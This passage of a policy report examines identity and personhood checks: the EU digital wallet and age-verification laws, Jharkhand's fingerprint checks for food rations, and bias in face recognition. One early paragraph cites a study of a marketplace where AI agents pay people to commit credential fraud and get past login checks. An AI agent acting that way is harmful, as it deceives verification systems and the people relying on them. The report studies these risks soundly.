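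The European Commission has also considered using the wallet to show that a user is human. Porcelli reports that a 2025 Commission discussion paper considers proof of holding the wallet's identity data sufficient, provided that a rate limit prevents people from reusing it. Without a limit, one person could vouch for thousands of programs.

The Commission has discussed a limited pseudonym of this kind as a defence against troll farms, but the current wallet design does not support it. One phone may also hold several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms, and people could still rent out their credentials. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks that include credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median of $25. At that price, the 52 false answers that could change the leader in a close election poll would cost $1,300.

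The law behind the wallet promises strong privacy. Lehmann quotes a passage that forbids credential issuers from obtaining data that would let them track how people use their credentials. In 2024, critics doubted that the wallet's design would keep the law's promise. *A wallet full of loopholes*, published by netzpolitik.org, quotes one who said that law enforcement would be able to trace every pseudonym back to a real person. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) sensibly proposed separating uses where people must identify themselves from uses where they must not.

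A voluntary wallet matters more if other laws require people to prove facts such as their age. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans for an EU Kids Act. It would ban children under 13 from social media, ban personal accounts for those under 15, and require special protections for older teenagers (Walsh 2026, *The EU Kids Act is going to force identity verification*). Age checks would also cover app stores, games and AI services, with the wallet as the long-term way to verify age (Burt 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

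Walsh argues that reliable age checks amount to identity verification for every adult. He is right that a site cannot pick out the children without checking the adults, but it does not need to learn who the adults are. In the EU's age-verification system, a provider checks a person once and issues a batch of single-use proofs, each showing only that the person is old enough. However, the provider has seen every proof it issued, so a provider and a site that shared records could work out who visited. Anonymous credentials of the kind Adler and colleagues proposed would prevent this.

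### Whether any of these laws target AI accounts

None of them does. The planned EU rules mention AI services, but as something children use, not as a source of accounts.

| Law or system | Main purpose | What the user proves | Limit on one adult running many AI accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2007–12 | Less abuse and libel | A name and a matching number, phone or card | Only if the site capped accounts per person |
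| Britain | Keep children from harmful material | Being an adult | None |
| Australia | Keep under-16s off social media | Being 16 or over | None |
| China's internet identity | Log in without giving each site a name | A legal identity, to the state | Depends on the service |
| EU wallet | Prove facts to governments and businesses | Depends on the request | None until wallets can limit pseudonyms |

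An age check is nearly useless against machines, because any adult can pass it for as many machine-run accounts as the site allows. Tying accounts to legal identities could do more, but only if someone limits the number of accounts per person and the identities are hard to steal. South Korea's experience suggests that identities are difficult to protect. The theft there exposed about four times as many people as there were fake comments in the industry campaign against net neutrality. If the stolen records included usable registration numbers, each person's record could have been used to pass a check that only matched a name with a number.

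## Who is shut out: biometric identity checks for food rations in India

A fingerprint check normally requires the person to be present, unlike a check of names and numbers. In 2016, the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring fingerprints from people collecting subsidised food. It introduced the requirement in a random order, so economists could estimate how much honest people lost. Nobody has made such an estimate for arXiv's endorsement rule or for the Orb.

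### Aadhaar at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System supplies cheap grain through local ration shops. Most recipients are entitled to 5 kg a month each. The dealers who run the shops have often sold some of the grain elsewhere for a higher price. A dealer can do this by claiming rations for people who have died or never existed, or by giving real customers less than they are owed.

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, irises and photograph, as Ideas for India explains. Each person is supposed to have only one, so it certifies much the same thing as a World ID, except that it also names the holder. The researchers' account of the reform in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* describes what Jharkhand required once it had put electronic machines in the shops:

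1. The household obtains an Aadhaar number.
2. It has the number linked to its ration account.
3. Someone from the household scans a fingerprint at every purchase.

The check can fail at each step. A field report from Jharkhand, published by South Asia Citizens Wire, describes households that had no number, households whose number a clerk had entered incorrectly, and people whose fingerprints the machine did not recognise. In other cases the machine accepted the fingerprint but gave the household's entitlement as "zero quantity". The investigators could not establish why.

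Small failure rates add up across the stages of an identity check. If 97% of households get through each of four stages (having an identity number, having it linked correctly, having a readable fingerprint and finding a working machine), and the failures are independent, only about 89% get their food.

### What the fingerprint checks did

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients. A lottery assigned 87 sub-districts to start the checks early and 45 to wait. The researchers then interviewed just under 4,000 households picked from the state's list of ration cards.

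Using that list was important because a survey of customers at the shops would have missed anyone who had given up going, and those people matter most in a study of exclusion. The researchers also compared what households received with what the state had sent to the shops, and treated the difference as theft or other loss.

| Outcome | Effect of the fingerprint checks alone |
|---|---|
| Value of food received, all households | No detectable change |
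| Value of food received, households with no linked number beforehand | Down about 10% |
| Cost of collecting the food, including time and wasted trips | Up about 17%, or 7 rupees a month |
| Grain that went missing | No detectable change |

About 23% of households had not linked a number before the checks began. If they lost 10% of their food and nobody else lost any, the average loss across all households was only 2.3%, which random error in a survey could easily hide. An official who looked only at the average could honestly have reported that the checks did no harm. Some of those households presumably linked a number during the study and got their full ration again, so those who never did probably lost more than 10%.

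The checks seem to have failed to reduce theft because they addressed the less common kind. A fingerprint is good evidence that somebody from the household came to the shop, but not of how much grain they took home. A dealer can ask for the fingerprint, record a sale of 25 kg and hand over 22 kg. An engineer's seal has the same weakness, because an engineer can seal a drawing without reading it.

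### When the state cut supplies

The machines also recorded every sale, and in 2017 the state began using those records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a practice it called reconciliation. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kg and records sales of 800 kg. The state assumes that the shop still has 200 kg and sends 800 kg the next month. If the dealer has already sold the 200 kg elsewhere, the shop has only 800 kg for customers who are owed 1,000 kg.

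Much less grain went missing after that, but at least a fifth of the reduction in supplies was food that legitimate households would otherwise have received. Even a household with a linked number and readable fingerprints could go short, because the dealer decided how to share out the remaining grain. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the two reforms. They blame this mainly on how the state managed the change, which suggests that introducing the reforms more carefully could have avoided much of the harm while keeping much of the saving.

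The evidence for the saving is weaker than the evidence from the first stage, because the state did not assign the supply cuts at random. Critics made this point in a rejoinder in Ideas for India, complaining that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that theft had fallen. They are right about the fingerprint checks, since the experiment found that these did not reduce theft. The estimate for the supply cuts compares periods before and after, so something else that changed in the same months could have contributed. Still, it is hard to think of a better explanation for dealers having less to steal than the state abruptly sending less grain.

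The improvement may not have lasted everywhere. Scroll.in reported that at a later public hearing in West Singhbhum, a district of Jharkhand, villagers described dealers taking more than half of their grain and manipulating the online records. People with complaints are the most likely to attend such a hearing, so the figure can't be applied to Jharkhand as a whole. But the villagers' accounts do show that a dealer who controls the machine can learn to produce the records the government expects.

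### Fallback procedures

A stricter check stops more wrongful claims but also turns away more people entitled to the benefit. The number turned away depends heavily on what happens after a failed scan. The shop could send a code to the customer's phone, scan another member of the household, or record the sale in a register with a neighbour as witness.

In this invented example, 1,000 households claim a ration and 20 of the claims are wrongful. The scanner stops 90% of the wrongful claims but also rejects 3% of the genuine households. The fallback lets four in five of those rejected genuine households collect their rations, but it also lets through a third of the wrongful claims that the scanner had stopped.

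| Rule | Wrongful claims paid | Genuine households refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 |
| Fingerprint, no fallback | 2 | 29 |
| Fingerprint with fallback | 8 | 6 |

Removing the fallback would stop six more wrongful claims and refuse 23 more genuine households, or about four for each wrongful claim stopped. A government that considered only fraud would remove the fallback. Whether the checks are worth having depends on how the harm to a hungry household compares with the cost of a stolen ration, and most people would consider the harm to the household far worse.

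Checking less often also helps. If a scan fails 2% of the time at random, 21.5% of households will fail at least once in a year of monthly checks, compared with 2% for a single annual check. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* describes a scheme devised by the state of Madhya Pradesh, in central India, that would have worked this way. An agency unconnected with the ration shops would scan each household once a year and issue bar-coded coupons to spend at the shops. The agency's pay would depend on how many households it served, so it would have a reason to keep trying when a scan failed. In Jharkhand the dealer operated the scanner and could profit from a failed scan by keeping the grain.

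Many failures are not random. Someone with badly worn fingertips will probably fail every time, and could lose a year's rations by failing an annual check. Such people would need a fallback even more under annual checks than under monthly ones.

### People with no identity document

People cannot link an identity number they do not have. More than 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, so fewer than 400 million are adults.

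More than 85% of people without identification live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026), a brief written with World Bank staff. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an identity document, but the share is below 70% in eight African countries. Within countries, poorer, rural and less educated people are less likely to have an identity document.

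The gap between men and women in having identification is small in most places and very large in a few. In Niger, 63% of men and 43% of women have identification, so a service that required it would admit about two women for every three men if both were equally interested in joining. In Guinea, 52% of men and 42% of women have identification.

Few of these people have rejected identification on principle. In seven countries with large gaps between the sexes, 47% of women without a document said the registration centre was too far away, 42% lacked the papers they needed to apply, and 35% mentioned the fee (they could give several reasons). Only 23% were uncomfortable about sharing personal information. Better privacy design, which takes up most of the literature on personhood credentials, would therefore do little for most of them. A registration van visiting their village might help much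 more.

The number of people without an identity document understates how many are shut out of online services. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, without access to a government digital identity that works online. People who have a digital identity may also be unable to use it. In Vietnam, 70% of adults have one, but fewer than 20% have ever used it.

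### Fingers and faces that machines misread

Manual work wears down fingerprint ridges, and skin becomes harder to scan with age. Some disabled people have no usable fingers. A food programme especially needs to reach these people, so fingerprints are a poor choice unless there is a good fallback. The Jharkhand trial measured the effect of the whole system, so its results cannot be used to separate the effect of worn fingertips from that of missing ID numbers or broken machines.

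There is better data on face recognition. Its errors, like those of iris scans, come in two kinds that affect different people. One kind is failing to recognise the same person, which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes largely to bad photographs. Poor lighting makes these failures more common for people with dark skin, and too much light does the same for people with fair skin. Cameras that aren't adjusted for very tall or very short people also cause errors, and presumably would for people in wheelchairs. Better lighting and an adjustable stand can fix much of this. Algorithms have also improved. Grother, who runs these tests at NIST, describes "broad durable gains" between 2017 and 2026 but warns that some organisations may still be using old software.

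The software can also mistake one person for another. NIST finds that the rate of these false matches varies with age, sex and region of birth even when the photographs are excellent, sometimes because the training data contained too few faces from a group. Checking for duplicate enrolments will therefore wrongly exclude a larger share of honest newcomers from some groups than from others.

The difference in wrongful refusals between groups grows with the size of the database. Suppose a million people from a woman's demographic group have enrolled, and the chance of a false match with each of them is 1 in 100 million. The system would then wrongly refuse her about 1% of the time. If the false match rate were ten times higher, it would wrongly refuse her about 9.5% of the time. These rates are invented, but NIST warns that searching a large database magnifies such differences.

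Banning people by their faces has the same weakness. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and banned some. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that these mistakes happened disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and that regulators then barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. A forum that used face recognition to keep out banned people could expect similar mistakes.

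### What carries over to online participation

The method carries over best. A website planning an identity check could require it from a random half of its existing members and count how many in each half still contribute three months later. Like the list of ration cards, the membership list includes people who give up and leave. The comparison would be most useful if the site reported it separately for members who seem likely to struggle with the check, such as those in countries where few people have identification, since the overall average could hide a large loss among them.

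This would still miss newcomers, because a site has no list of the people who would have joined. The problem is worse for software projects that automatically close strangers' requests. Exclusion online is also easier to overlook, because a family that needs food will keep returning to the ration shop and may complain to an official, while a rejected programmer can find something else to do.

Some of these barriers also apply to identity checks for online participation. Distance to an Orb matters much as distance to a registration centre does. A site that asks only for a phone number may indirectly require an identity document, because 155 countries require one to register a SIM card. Worldwide, about 41% of adults without an identity document say that they cannot buy a SIM card.

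Wrongly excluding someone usually does much less harm online. Someone who cannot post on one forum can use another, but a poor household that loses its ration may have no other food it can afford. A forum can therefore reasonably accept an error rate that would be indefensible in a ration shop. Online exclusion is more serious when it takes away income, as it does for people who live partly on survey fees, or when it keeps people from responding to a government consultation on a law that will affect them.

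Forums also have easier fallbacks than ration shops for people who cannot be verified. A ration shop has to decide at once whether to hand over the grain, and cannot easily get it back. A forum can let an unverified person write one post a day and hold each post until a moderator has read it. Attackers will use this route too, but the daily limit and the wait will slow any flood of posts, at least until they open more accounts. Poll organisers cannot do this, but they could offer a second way to verify, such as a home interview for people who have no document or whose face the software does not recognise.
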